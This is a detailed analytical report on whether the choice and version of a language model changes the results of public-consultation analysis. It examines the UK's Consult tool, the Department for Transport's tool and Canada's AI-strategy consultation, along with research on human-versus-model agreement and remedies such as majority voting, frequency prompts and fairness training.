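With five runs of each snapshot, a test on a single set of opinions can reach significance at the 0.05 level but may still miss a large change. Suppose every summary mentions support and opposition, but the wheelchair question appears in four of the old snapshot's five summaries and only one of the new snapshot's. If distance is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap, the average distance is 0.23 between snapshots and 0.13 within them, an excess of about 0.09. Of the 252 ways to label five of the ten summaries as old and five as new, 52 give an excess at least that large, so the p-value is 0.21. With ten runs of each snapshot and the question appearing in eight old summaries and two new ones, the p-value falls to 0.023.

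A high p-value from a few runs is therefore poor evidence that an update is harmless. If a consultation has several questions, analysts can combine them by shuffling the snapshot labels separately within each question and adding up the excesses. With two questions and three runs of each snapshot per question, the smallest possible p-value is 4/400, or 0.01.

If the new snapshot doesn't allow the old settings, the test measures the combined effect of changing the model and its settings. That is still useful to the city, which has to adopt both. The result doesn't indicate which snapshot is better.

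The city also has to run the old snapshot before Microsoft retires it. On Azure's most widely available deployment type, Microsoft offers the replacement about 90 days before retirement. In its separate government clouds, the two versions usually overlap for only 30 days.

### Could an outsider repeat the UK's analysis?

The UK government's Consult tool shows how difficult it can be to find out which snapshot produced an analysis. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a transparency record for the tool in May 2025, which describes the method in some detail. The tool first adds context to the consultation question and classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then draws up themes from batches of responses with the same classification, merges and rewords them, and maps each response to the final list. An update could affect any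 of these steps, and a change to an early step would affect the later ones. For example, if a new snapshot classified more responses as disagreement, the batches would change and so might the themes.

DSIT's record names the model as GPT-4o, but under "model version" it gives "2024-02-01 - API Version". Microsoft explains that the API version specifies how a customer's software communicates with a model, and is separate from the version of the model itself. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI API preview lifecycle* names API versions by date, such as 2024-06-01. The date in the record can't be a GPT-4o snapshot, because the earliest one is from 13 May 2024. Azure offered that snapshot and two later ones, and the record doesn't show which of them Consult used.

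An outsider could still rebuild much of the process, because the team has published its code for generating and mapping themes as a package called ThemeFinder. Repeating a particular analysis would also require the exact code used, the settings, the responses and the list of themes as edited by civil servants. Departments share past responses with the team under formal agreements, and the record does not link to those responses.

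The model may also no longer be available. Microsoft has retired two of the three GPT-4o versions and scheduled the third for retirement on 1 October 2026. OpenAI scheduled only the oldest version for shutdown on its own service in October. An outsider might therefore still find a later version there, but couldn't tell whether it was the one originally used.

Consult's published scores don't show the effect of an update either. Its F1 score for agreement with reviewers was 0.76 on a Scottish Government consultation, and the Department for Transport cites scores of 0.79 and 0.82 from a later evaluation. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, reports 0.816 on a consultation about disability benefits. It doesn't name a model or version, so nobody outside the team can match these scores to snapshots.

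The consultations also covered different topics and had different review processes. For disability benefits, Incubator for AI had two people independently check a sample of responses, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes before the team measured the 0.816 score. The Scottish evaluation had no such double review. Its score also isn't directly comparable with the team's earlier tests on past consultations because, according to Incubator for AI's *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, the team has since changed how themes are reviewed and introduced a new interface for checking the mapping. The Department for Transport, which built a similar tool, says such scores depend partly on the quality of the human analysis used for comparison.

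Scores can also change a lot within one consultation. On campaign responses about disability benefits, Incubator for AI measured F1 scores of about 0.42 and 0.46 against two sets of reviewers. In the next phase, with one reviewer per response, the score was about 0.86. This increase is several times larger than the rise from 0.76 to 0.82. Policy experts may have refined the themes between the phases, as they did for the main consultation.

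In *Internal i.AI contributors to ThemeFinder*, the Incubator for AI tells developers to run a set of benchmark tests whenever they change the process. Running those tests several times on two named model snapshots, with the code and data unchanged, would show how much the update alone affected the scores.

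## Are the differences larger than those between human summarizers?

Prose summaries by different models probably don't differ more than those by different people. Models' summaries of the same news article resemble one another more than people's do, though nobody seems to have made this comparison for summaries of participants' opinions. In theme mapping, capable models disagree with people about as much as people disagree with one another. The question is still open for theme generation, because researchers have not measured how much two teams of people would differ.

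Each task needs its own baseline because some tasks give people more room to differ. Two council officers who share a list with the labels "support", "opposition" and "wheelchair access" can disagree only about which labels apply to a response. If each officer makes their own list, one may put wheelchair access under "design of bus stops". If each writes a summary, they can also differ in what they mention and how much space they give it.

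### Two people with the same list

The largest test of theme mapping is the evaluation of Consult on the UK's disability benefits consultation, which Incubator for AI published in August 2025. 125 people reviewed Consult's mapping of 87,738 responses to 17 questions. In the first phase, two reviewers independently checked 1,000 responses to each question. They chose identical themes for 65% of the responses, with an F1 score of 0.710 between them. In the second phase, a single reviewer checked up to 5,000 responses to each question. Consult's themes matched the reviewer's exactly for 73% of these, with an F1 of 0.816. Incubator for AI concludes that the tool's mapping is at least as good as a human process.

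The figures don't support that conclusion, because reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ticks they disagreed with. A hurried reviewer who changes nothing therefore counts as agreeing with the tool, and the median review took 19 seconds.

The shared starting point also places Consult between the two reviewers. Suppose Consult gives a response theme A, one reviewer adds B, and the other adds C. Consult then differs from each reviewer by one theme, while the reviewers differ from each other by two.

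F1(Consult, reviewer 1) = 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67

F1(reviewer 1, reviewer 2) = 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50

Consult scores higher with each reviewer than the reviewers do with each other, although both think it missed something. Reviewers often added themes they thought were missing. In the second phase, they added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498.

The same thing happens with exact matches. If two reviewers each leave 73% of responses unchanged, and their changes are unrelated, they will both leave the same response unchanged only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). They can match on the rest only by making the same correction. Real reviewers tend to leave the same easy responses alone, which helps explain why they reached 65%. Even so, this design would tend to give the tool a higher match rate than the reviewers, whether or not its labels were good.

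The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between. The campaign responses in the same evaluation allow a comparison within the first phase, where the two sets of reviewers had an F1 of about 0.48 with each other and Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them. The reviewers agreed with each other slightly more than Consult agreed with them, even though the design favors the tool, but the confidence intervals overlap. Comparing Consult's later campaign score of 0.86 with the reviewers' 0.48 would make the tool look far more consistent than people, but it would mix the phases, as the main consultation's headline figures do.

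The government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports a similar result for a review of the water sector. Consult had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. Experts spent 22 hours checking Consult's results, so they probably started from its labels too.

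The press release also reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison is less even because Consult had two chances to match a group, while each group had only one. Consult can have matched both groups at most 55% of the time, because whenever it did, the groups also matched each other. Its match rates with the two groups therefore add up to at most 138% (83% plus 55%), or an average of at most 69% per group.

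People's agreement with one another also varies widely between consultations. In its Scottish evaluation, Incubator for AI mentions an earlier test in which two reviewers reached an F1 of 0.81, higher than the 0.76 Consult scored in Scotland. Together with the figures above, this gives a range of 0.48 to 0.81 for agreement between people, which is much wider than the gap between tool and people in any of these evaluations.

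### When people label without seeing the tool's answers

The Department for Transport ran a blind test of its own tool, which combines the answers of several Gemini models. People labelled the responses without seeing the tool's labels, and the tool did not have theirs. The department measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. The correction matters because most themes are absent from most responses. If two people each tick a theme for a random 10% of responses, they will agree 82% of the time, mostly because neither ticked it. If they agreed 92% of the time instead, kappa would be only 0.56 (1 − 0.08 / 0.18).

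| Responses | Measure | Two people | Tool and people | Did people see the tool's labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, main consultation | F1 | 0.71 | 0.82 (later phase) | Yes |
| Disability benefits, campaign | F1 | 0.48 | 0.42 and 0.46 | Yes |
| Water sector | F1 | 0.74 | 0.79 and 0.82 | Probably |
| Eight survey questions, labelled by crowd-workers | Kappa | 0.34–0.54 | 0.37–0.56 | No |
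| One question on transport strategy, labelled by researchers | Kappa | 0.77 | 0.60 | No |
| Survey of Kharkiv residents | Kappa | 0.75 | 0.92 | Yes |

On each of the eight survey questions, the tool agreed with crowd-workers slightly more than they agreed with one another, by 0.02 to 0.05. The department also compared the tool with the majority vote of the three crowd-workers who labelled each response. Across the first five questions, the tool's average kappa with the majority was 0.69, and the crowd-workers' was 0.67. Across the other three, the figures were 0.68 and 0.71. The tool roughly matched the crowd-workers even though the comparison favoured them, since each crowd-worker's own vote helped decide the majority.

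The transport strategy question is the only blind test here against professional researchers, who agreed with each other considerably more than with the tool. They had drawn up the list of themes together from an earlier batch of responses and discussed new themes as they came up, so they shared an understanding that the tool lacked. The sample was only 50 responses, but a trained team working together is a more demanding baseline than three crowd-workers and closer to how a ministry would do the job by hand.

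These tests compare one tool with people. To find out whether changing the model matters more than changing the person, researchers need several of each. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) has that design, though it covers general text classification. Three researchers and 13 models independently classified the same 100 texts from each of several earlier studies. The more capable models agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another, but weaker models did not always do so. Replacing a person with a weak model could therefore change the results more than replacing them with another person.

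Both people and models agree less on harder material. In *Decoding Complexity*, Kirsten, Buckmann and colleagues (2024) had two people and two OpenAI models tag interview transcripts using the same list of tags. According to the Department for Transport, kappa between the two people ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 depending on the task, while GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.97 on simpler tasks and 0.56 on more complex ones.

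The department also cites a 2023 experiment by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, in which pairs of trained annotators chose the same category 79% of the time, pairs of crowd-workers 56%, and pairs of ChatGPT runs 97%. The last figure compares runs of the same model at a low temperature, while the other two compare different people, so it doesn't show that different models agree with one another more than people do.

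### Two people drawing up the list

For theme generation, the Department for Transport again compared its tool with people in two ways. In the blind test, the tool found 75% (about 124 of 165) of the themes that people had independently listed for 11 questions. In live consultations, reviewers started from the tool's list, read a random sample of responses, and added, removed or reworded themes. The tool's original list contained 90% of the 480 main themes in the reviewers' final lists. Agreement on theme mapping was also higher when researchers corrected the tool's labels (an F1 of 0.93) than in the blind test (0.75).

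The blind figures are the fairer test of whether the tool and people reach the same result independently. The live figures measure how much a reviewer wanted to change, which depends on how carefully the reviewer checked. The gap between the blind and live figures doesn't cleanly measure the tool's influence on reviewers, because the datasets differ. Most of the blind responses came from paid survey participants, while the live ones came from real consultations, some of which the department analysed after upgrading its models. The department also warns that it may have tuned the tool to the blind datasets while developing it, which would inflate those scores.

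Both tests included the same call for ideas, on an integrated transport strategy. In the blind test, where researchers worked alone, the tool found an average of 75% of their themes for three questions, and 60% of the tool's own themes matched one of theirs. In the live test, where reviewers started from the tool's list, the figures were 84% and 89% across 19 questions. Perhaps reviewers kept more of the tool's themes because it had found real ones that people overlook, or perhaps they were reluctant to delete a plausible theme once they had seen it. The researchers working alone also had only 200 responses per question, so they may have seen fewer themes.

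Whether 75% is good depends on how many themes two independent human teams would share, and that figure is missing. The department looked for studies comparing lists that separate human teams drew up from the same data, and found none. It suggests that researchers avoid this because they normally agree on a shared list. That is a reasonable way to work, but the finished list doesn't show where they disagreed.

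People don't always agree on whether two themes match, either. The department describes Player and colleagues' test of a model called DECOTA, in which two researchers judged whether each human theme had a counterpart on the model's list. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.67 to 1.0 across the datasets, so some of the apparent difference between any two lists depends on who matches them.

Models may also use broader or narrower themes than people do, though neither tendency looks like a fixed trait of models. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a model attached more labels to each passage than a human annotator did (2.33 against 1.85 on one dataset), but it used fewer distinct labels overall and grouped them into fewer, larger themes. The Department for Transport saw the reverse with some past consultations, where people had used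 broad themes such as "Benefits (general)" while its tool listed specific benefits.

A model's list can also differ from a human one without being worse. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), four evaluators chose between human and model labels for interview material without knowing which was which, and preferred the model's in 58 of 95 choices. All four agreed in only five of about 24 comparisons, each time preferring the model's. If each had chosen independently with a 61% chance of preferring the model's, all four would have agreed about four times. The evaluators therefore agreed little more than chance would predict, so any single person's list is an unreliable standard.

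### What these tests can show about rare views

Incubator for AI reports that reviewers' corrections hardly changed the order of the themes in the disability benefits consultation. On average, a theme moved half a place, and none moved more than three. However, the comparison left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, so it provides very little evidence about minority views. If a question had 5,000 responses, for example, the comparison would exclude a concern that 249 people raised.

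In the Scottish evaluation, Incubator for AI published counts for every theme on one question. Reviewers' corrections raised the rarest theme from six responses to ten, but it stayed in last place, so the undercount did not affect its rank. Consult had missed 17% of the mentions that reviewers counted for the three most common themes, and 31% for the other seven. This is only one question, and the reviewers were again editing the tool's labels, but the result suggests that less common themes can lose a larger share of their mentions.

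Small errors in the counts can also change which themes readers see. The Independent Water Commission (2025) used Consult to help identify themes and, for some open questions, reported only the five most common. On one question with 361 answers, the fourth theme appeared in 10% of responses and the fifth in 9%, a difference of about four people.

A view may also fit none of the themes. Reviewers marked 4.5% of the disability benefits responses as making a point that the list did not cover. In Scotland, reviewers used "Other" 793 times and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they were replacing Consult's label "No Reason Given", so some respondents had apparently given a reason that the tool missed. Reviewers also used "Other" for general negativity and sometimes by mistake, so the true number of missing views is smaller than these counts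 suggest. They later said that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's longer list, which suggests that the tool had detected these views but lost them when the list was condensed.

The Department for Transport's tool lists rare themes separately, and 90% of the rare themes on the lists after review were already on the tool's list. But a reviewer who reads a sample of responses is unlikely to discover a rare theme that the tool missed. In its worked example, the department recommends reading 120 responses to catch themes that at least 5% of people raise. A concern raised by one person in 1,000 has only an 11% chance of appearing in a sample that size. The 90% figure therefore mostly shows that reviewers kept the rare themes the tool gave them. The blind test did not score rare themes separately.

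Incubator for AI checked whether Consult was less accurate for disabled respondents and found almost no difference, with F1 scores of 0.819 for people who reported a disability and 0.815 for those who did not. This is reassuring, but the check grouped responses by who wrote them, so it doesn't test whether the tool handles unusual opinions as well as common ones.

### Two people writing a summary

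Researchers have known for decades that people summarise the same text differently. Organisers of DUC, a 2004 summarisation contest, collected up to four human summaries of each of 489 news documents, so that no single writer's choices would decide what counted as a good summary. Later collections included up to 11 human summaries per text for the same reason.

*References Matter* (2025) uses DUC and two other such collections to compare people with models. SummEval has 11 human summaries of each of 100 news articles, and GUMSum has five summaries of each of 48 documents from 12 genres. The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and small Llama and Qwen models each write one summary of every text. They compared every pair of summaries of the same text by shared words and phrases, sentence structure, and the similarity of their embeddings. The models' summaries varied far less than the people's,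 especially in structure and meaning.

Human summaries of the same text had little wording in common. The researchers scored each summary against the others using ROUGE, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 100, and the averages were only 25 to 29. On SummEval, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of an article differed by an average of about 35 points on one version of ROUGE. The gap was much smaller for the language models.

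Part of that last contrast is due to the number of scores, because the highest and lowest of 11 scores usually lie further apart than the highest and lowest of four. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a range of 35 points among 11 summaries corresponds to about 23 among four. The pairwise comparisons don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

Instructions probably account for some of the human variation too. The models all received the same short prompt with a strict length, such as three sentences. People's summaries were most alike in GUMSum, where the writers followed detailed guidelines. Two officers with a tight brief might therefore differ less than the study's human writers did. Each model wrote only one summary per text, so the measured differences between models include an unknown amount of run-to-run variation. Even with that included, they were smaller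 than the differences between people.

More recent models also write alike. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five collections, including news, science and EU law. All five models tended to use a less varied vocabulary and simpler sentences than people did, follow the order of the source more closely, and shorten it less. The study used only one human summary of each source, so it doesn't show how much people differ from one another.

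The uniformity of summaries doesn't indicate whether they are good or bad. In *References Matter*, three readers generally scored the models' summaries at least as highly as the human ones. But in Liu and colleagues' study, readers preferred the human summary to each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, mainly because it was more informative and faithful to the source. The two studies used different texts, models and human writers, which may explain the opposite results.

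None of these texts were participants' opinions. A news article usually has one main event, and its author has already put the important facts first. Nobody has done that for a hundred opinions about a bus lane, so the summarizer has to decide which ones matter. Both models and people might vary more on such material. No published study appears to have given the same set of opinions to several people and several models and compared all the summaries. The same gap exists for consensus statements, since Tessler and colleagues had only one human mediator in each group.

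### Similar summaries, different labels

Najera and colleagues' four models shared almost no theme labels for the SNAP comments. This is compatible with the finding that models write similar summaries, because the studies measured different things. Texts can differ in their wording, their meaning, and which of the available points they include.

Suppose a third model, R, summarises the bus-lane consultation as "Six in ten want the lane, while three in ten are against it." Model P's summary, "Most residents support the bus lane. A substantial minority oppose it," gives the same two positions in almost entirely different words. Model Q's summary repeats P's word for word and adds a sentence about wheelchair users. A count of shared words would place Q much closer to P than R is, but the council would learn something different only from Q, which reports a problem that P and R leave out.

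The overlap score for the SNAP labels counted synonyms as different themes. Embeddings of whole summaries have the opposite weakness, since two texts can score as similar even if one omits an important detail. Similar style is even weaker evidence that two models selected the same content, because they can write equally plain sentences about different concerns.

The SNAP test with a fixed list gives the clearest evidence on selection, because the models could not differ in wording and still chose different categories for many comments. Two models that write similar prose may therefore report different themes. The low overlap in labels does not show that models differ more than people, since two people who each wrote one- or two-word labels for 1,260 comments might also share very few.

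### Agreement about what to leave out

If models do select the same points more consistently than people, that could disadvantage someone with an unusual view. Suppose four officers each summarise the bus-lane opinions, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning wheelchair access. The chance that at least one of them mentions it is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). If four models each have the same 30% chance but always make the same choice as one another, the chance that at least one mentions it is only 30%.

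Measures of agreement can't detect when two summaries omit the same view, because the shared omission doesn't make them differ. Only comparing the summaries with the original opinions would reveal it. In Cunningham and colleagues' parliamentary summaries, for example, all five models tended to drop speeches from the middle of a debate.

*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 novels with Wikipedia's plot summaries, which several people usually write together, by matching each sentence to the chapters it described. The Wikipedia summaries covered the books fairly evenly. Seven of the models gave more weight to later chapters than Wikipedia did, and this emphasis was stronger when they had the full text than when they had only the title and author. Most models also skipped more chapters than the human summaries, which left out 22% on average,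 compared with 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 45% for the smaller models.

A consultation has no plot, so there is no reason to expect opinion summaries to favour the ending as the models' novel summaries did. But the study of novels shows that a model can be thorough and still share the other models' bias. GPT-5.4 skipped only 17% of chapters, fewer than the human summaries did, yet it favoured the ending as strongly as any model in the study.

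## How can an organiser keep the choice of model from deciding the result?

An organiser can reduce the model's effect on the result but probably can't remove it. The most useful precautions are to use several models to identify views, keep what each one found, and publish enough for outsiders to repeat the analysis. Most of the other remedies that researchers have tested on more than one model made summaries fairer or more consistent, but some increased the differences between models.

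### Why the choice of model needs defending

People who answer a consultation don't choose the model that summarises their answers, and they see only one summary, so they can't tell whether another model would have mentioned their concern. If they try to check, they may get a different result. The Department for Transport, for example, acknowledges that its own tool's output isn't fully reproducible. A wheelchair user whose concern is missing from the bus-lane summary can't find out whether the council considered it or never saw it. Even if the summaries are accurate on average, this is a problem of legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept a result they dislike.

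One reply is that the choice of human analysts is just as arbitrary. Residents don't choose the council officer either, and two officers would write different summaries. Officials sometimes read only a sample of the responses to a very large consultation, while the department's tool processes all of them. In research the department published in 2023, members of the public were generally comfortable with AI analysing responses, partly because people would still write the final document. But in a survey the department cites, only 30% of respondents said they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks.

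The counterargument is that people can question an analyst. A councillor can ask the officer why wheelchair access is missing, and the officer can give a reason or admit a mistake. A model can also produce a reason, and the department's tool attaches a comment justifying each theme, but a plausible comment doesn't prove what caused the output. The department also hoped to use the model's probabilities for its labels to identify the doubtful ones, but the model gave every label tested a probability close to 1, including those that reviewers considered wrong.

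Being able to question officials only helps if they answer. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports that a spokesperson for the office of Canada's AI minister did not comment when the technology news site BetaKit asked how the office had weighted the responses to its consultation. Anyone with the model snapshot, the prompt and the opinions can also test a model in ways they couldn't test a person, by running it fifty times or by swapping the numbers of supporters and opponents to see whether the summary changes to match. The legitimacy objection is therefore much stronger against a model that outsiders can't identify or run.

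The difference in scale between teams of analysts and a single tool is harder to remove. The Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year, and a single tool could repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas separate teams would make different mistakes.

### Several models and a majority vote

The department's tool uses several models, but it combines their work differently at each stage. To generate themes, it runs the analysis several times and shuffles the responses each time, so that no response is always in the middle of the file. It then merges similar themes from all the runs, so a theme that only one run found can stay on the list. To map responses to themes, it counts a response towards a theme only if most of the models assign it.

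A vote is useful when each model is usually right. Suppose three models each have a probability p of spotting a theme in a response, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them spot it is

3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.9, the vote raises the chance of success to 0.97. If p is 0.3, as it might be for an unusual concern, the vote lowers the chance to 0.22. Keeping everything that any model finds would instead raise it from 0.3 to 0.66, but would also keep every model's false alarms.

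In the bus-lane consultation, a vote among models can delete a view. Models P, Q and R each list themes, and only Q lists wheelchair access. If the city keeps only the themes that at least two models list, it drops wheelchair access before counting how many residents raised it. Even if the city adds the theme back by hand, the vote can still undercount it during mapping. If Q assigns the theme to all ten residents who raised it, P to two of them and R to none, the official count is two.

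The department addresses this with a separate search for "golden insights", its term for points that perhaps only a few people made but that could matter for policy. Reviewers check them alongside the main themes and can reword or drop them. In the bus-lane example, the point about wheelchair access could reach the officer this way without winning a vote.

The search for rare themes gives reviewers a lot to read. In a consultation on driving test bookings, with about 25,600 responses per question, the final lists averaged 64 rare themes and 16 main themes per question. Some reviewers asked for clearer guidance on how the two differed. The choice of model matters here too, because the model selects which of thousands of unusual remarks might be important.

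The department reports, without giving figures, that using several models improved both theme generation and mapping, and that voting particularly helped to rank themes. Because the finished tool uses only Gemini models, the tests don't show what a vote between models from different companies would achieve. Voting can't restore a view that every model misses, and using several companies' models might not add much variety, since Tamme and colleagues found that Anthropic's models agreed with one another only slightly more than models from other companies did.

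The tool must process the responses again for each extra model, but people's time probably costs more. Reviewing the themes took an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses read. A medium-sized consultation costs £80,000 to £100,000 without the tool, and the department still estimates that the tool saves 50% to 70% of that. The department also had to rewrite and retest its prompts whenever it changed models, so a tool that uses models from four companies would need this work more often.

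An organiser can also use the disagreement between models instead of settling it by a vote. The department suggests that a future version could flag responses on which its models differ, so that an expert can read them. Najera and colleagues' audit of the SNAP comments applies the same principle.

### Canada's four models

Canada's government used models from several companies to process responses to its 2025 consultation on AI strategy. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), by the innovation ministry (ISED), lists Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. They were part of a "classification pipeline" that cleaned 64,600 responses to 26 questions and sorted them into themes and subthemes. ISED also used SimpleSurvey, a commercial survey tool, to analyse keywords, topics and sentiment.

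ISED doesn't explain how it combined the four models' outputs. All four may have labelled every response and voted. A strict majority would then need three models, so a view that only two noticed could be dropped. Each model may instead have processed a quarter of the responses, so that only one model read each person's answer. Or one model may have drawn up the themes and the others applied them, which would give the first far more influence. Only some of these arrangements would protect the result from the quirks of a single model.

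People reviewed the work at several stages to ensure that at least 90% of responses were sorted into the right categories. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that ISED did not disclose the prompts or how it determined success. A model could also reach 90% and still leave out something serious. In the bus-lane consultation, it could do so by sorting the ninety comments from supporters and opponents correctly and misfiling all ten wheelchair comments.

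ISED did look for unusual views. Outside research experts suggested using reports from the government's AI task force to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions", but ISED doesn't report what that search found. ISED says that its report paraphrases some of the pipeline's text and uses some of it directly. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, credits ISED with being open about its use of generative AI. Few readers would otherwise have known that models had written part of the text.

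### What happened when somebody else summarised the reports

The task force's 28 members had written 32 reports, which the government processed in the same way and then published. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, uploaded all 32 to ChatGPT and to Perplexity, an AI search service, and asked each for the main themes and areas of disagreement. Geist reports in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the results overlapped considerably with the official summary but also included disagreements that the summary had smoothed over.

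The most important disagreement was about regulation. Nearly all the experts thought that people must trust AI before they will adopt it. Some wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. Geist writes that the official summary treats trust as a settled objective. The section on trust in the French edition, *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026), supports this reading. It describes broad support for safeguards and streamlined regulation and mentions no dispute between the experts.

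Geist's criticism is only partly fair on government support for companies. The official summary discusses procurement, including the idea that government should be an early customer for Canadian AI. But it leaves out some experts' argument that grants shield companies from competition without bringing them customers. It even lists grants among the investments that would help companies grow.

Geist's informal check doesn't show that ChatGPT and Perplexity preserve disagreement better than the four models ISED used. He doesn't give the model versions or report repeated runs. He asked specifically for areas of disagreement, which ISED may not have done, and such a prompt will produce more of them. Officials had also shaped the government's text, so its cautious tone could have come from them, from the prompt or from the models.

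It does show that a second summary can reveal an omission with little effort, if somebody then goes back to the sources. Jaxson Khan, a former policy adviser at the ministry, noticed a similar pattern when he looked through some of the reports themselves. He concluded that the diagnosis was "often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not", BetaKit reports. The 32 reports came to only 348 pages, which one BetaKit reporter read in full, according to Pixel Envy's *Engagements on Canada's Next A.I. Strategy*. An organiser can have a person check the summary against every source in a collection that small, but has to rely on samples when there are 64,600 responses.

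### Settling the positions before writing

A summary-writing model normally makes two kinds of decision at once. It decides what the group thinks, and it decides how to word it. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* separates them. One model reads each film review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as plot, pacing and performances. A fixed rule then finds the overall description that differs least from all the reviews together:

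D(ω) = Σᵢ d(ω, Kᵢ)

Here ω is a possible description of the group's view, Kᵢ is the set of positions in review i, and d counts the differences between ω and Kᵢ. The simplest form of the rule, shown here, adds up these differences. A model puts the description into words only after the rule has chosen it.

In the bus-lane consultation, the simple rule picks "residents support the lane" because that description differs from the views of thirty people, while "residents oppose the lane" differs from the views of sixty. The result leaves out the thirty opponents. The paper's version of the rule can produce a mixed verdict, but a council would do better to keep the counts of 60, 30 and 10 and require the writer to report all three. If the list of aspects covers only support, cost and parking, no rule can recover the wheelchair question.

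The researchers compared five writing models, and GPT-4.1 scored their summaries from 1 to 10. When the models had to combine the reviews while writing, coverage of the critics' opinions ranged from 1.45 for a small Llama model to 7.17 for Qwen3 14B. When the positions were settled before writing, it ranged only from 6.88 to 7.21. This is strong evidence that settling the positions first greatly improves weak models' coverage. It doesn't show that the choice of model stops mattering, because a single model, Qwen2.5 72B, extracted all the opinions. An error at that stage would be passed to all five writing models, and their summaries would share it.

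### Stating the frequencies

An easier option is to change the prompt. Huang and colleagues' REFER method prompts the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a summary that reflects those numbers. An organiser can do this with any commercial model, without special software.

The researchers tested it on five models from 2024 or earlier, using sets of eight product reviews or thirty political tweets. It generally helped the larger models, especially when the prompt also told them to reason step by step. Llama 3.1 8B often did worse, and in one example it wrote the summary without counting first. The fairest results came from a prompt that supplied the true counts, so an organiser who has already mapped the responses should include those counts in the prompt instead of asking the model to guess them.

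Telling a model the mix of opinions can also make its summaries worse. Li and colleagues tried a prompt of this kind on three small models. The summaries became fairer overall, but a judge model usually preferred the originals. For Gemma 2, the original summaries led by 43 percentage points on fluency and 51 on factual accuracy. For Mistral, the lead was at most six points.

### Training a model to be fair

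Li and colleagues propose extra training, which they call FairPO. For each set of documents, the model writes three summaries. The first uses all the documents. The second leaves out a tenth of them, taken from the group that the first summary over-represented, and the third leaves out a tenth from the group it under-represented. The training then teaches the model to prefer the fairest of the three to the least fair, with more weight on examples that correct a bias found across all the document sets.

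Training with FairPO made all three models fairer and left their summaries about as good as before. Human readers compared 30 pairs of summaries, each with one from a model trained with FairPO and one from a model trained in a more standard way. They judged the FairPO summary fairer in 18 pairs and the other fairer in nine. The method requires a model whose parameters the organiser can change and 1,000 labelled sets of documents for each kind of material, and few councils have either.

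### Fairer models are not always more alike

An organiser who wants the choice of model to matter less needs to know whether a remedy brings the models closer together, which can be worked out from the published scores. Each gap below is the difference between the highest and lowest model scores.

| Remedy and material | Models | Measure | Gap without it | Gap with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling positions first, film reviews | 5 | Coverage of opinions, 1–10 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
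| Same, without the two Llama models | 3 | Showing contrasts between critics, 1–10 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Frequency prompt, product reviews | 5 | Mismatch with the source's mix of opinions | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| Frequency prompt, political tweets | 5 | Same | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Fairness training, three collections | 3 | Equal Coverage × 100 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Fairness training, three collections | 3 | Coverage Parity × 100 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

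The frequency rows compare step-by-step prompts with and without the request to count. On product reviews, the gap between models narrowed partly because Llama 3.1 8B, which had been the fairest of the five, got worse. On tweets, the gap grew because the prompt helped some models much more than others. Fairness training widened the gap in individual summaries, where the models started out almost equally fair and improved by different amounts, but it made their consistent tilts across a whole collection more similar.

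Settling the positions first narrowed the gap in coverage between models, mostly by improving the two Llama models' coverage. The other three already covered opinions about equally well. GPT-5's score for showing where critics disagreed fell from 6.66 to 5.13, while the two Qwen models' scores stayed about the same or improved. An organiser choosing between strong models might therefore make them less alike by adopting the method.

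These are small differences between single sets of scores, and some could be due to chance. The scores measure how fair or complete the summaries were, not whether they mentioned the same views. No study has tested whether any of the three remedies makes different models report the same minority views in a public consultation.

### Letting participants rate rival drafts

Showing participants what other models would have written is the most direct remedy for the legitimacy objection. The organiser has several models draft a summary or consensus statement from the same opinions, removes the models' names, shuffles the drafts and asks participants to rate them. Participants then have some say in which model's draft represents them, even if they never learn the model's name.

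There is little evidence for letting participants choose between drafts from different models. The groups in Bakker and colleagues' experiment usually preferred a large model's statements to a small one's, which suggests that people can tell such drafts apart, but it doesn't show whether choosing between them would make people more willing to accept the result.

An average can hide a minority's low ratings, so the council should look at each group's ratings separately. It should also pick raters from every theme, because a random dozen of the hundred residents would leave out all ten wheelchair respondents about a quarter of the time.

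For a summary, the council still needs the counts, because ratings don't show whether the text reports each view in proportion. Rating also takes participants' time, and many people who answer a consultation won't come back for a second round. Rating probably works better for small groups drafting a consensus statement, whose members have to approve the text anyway.

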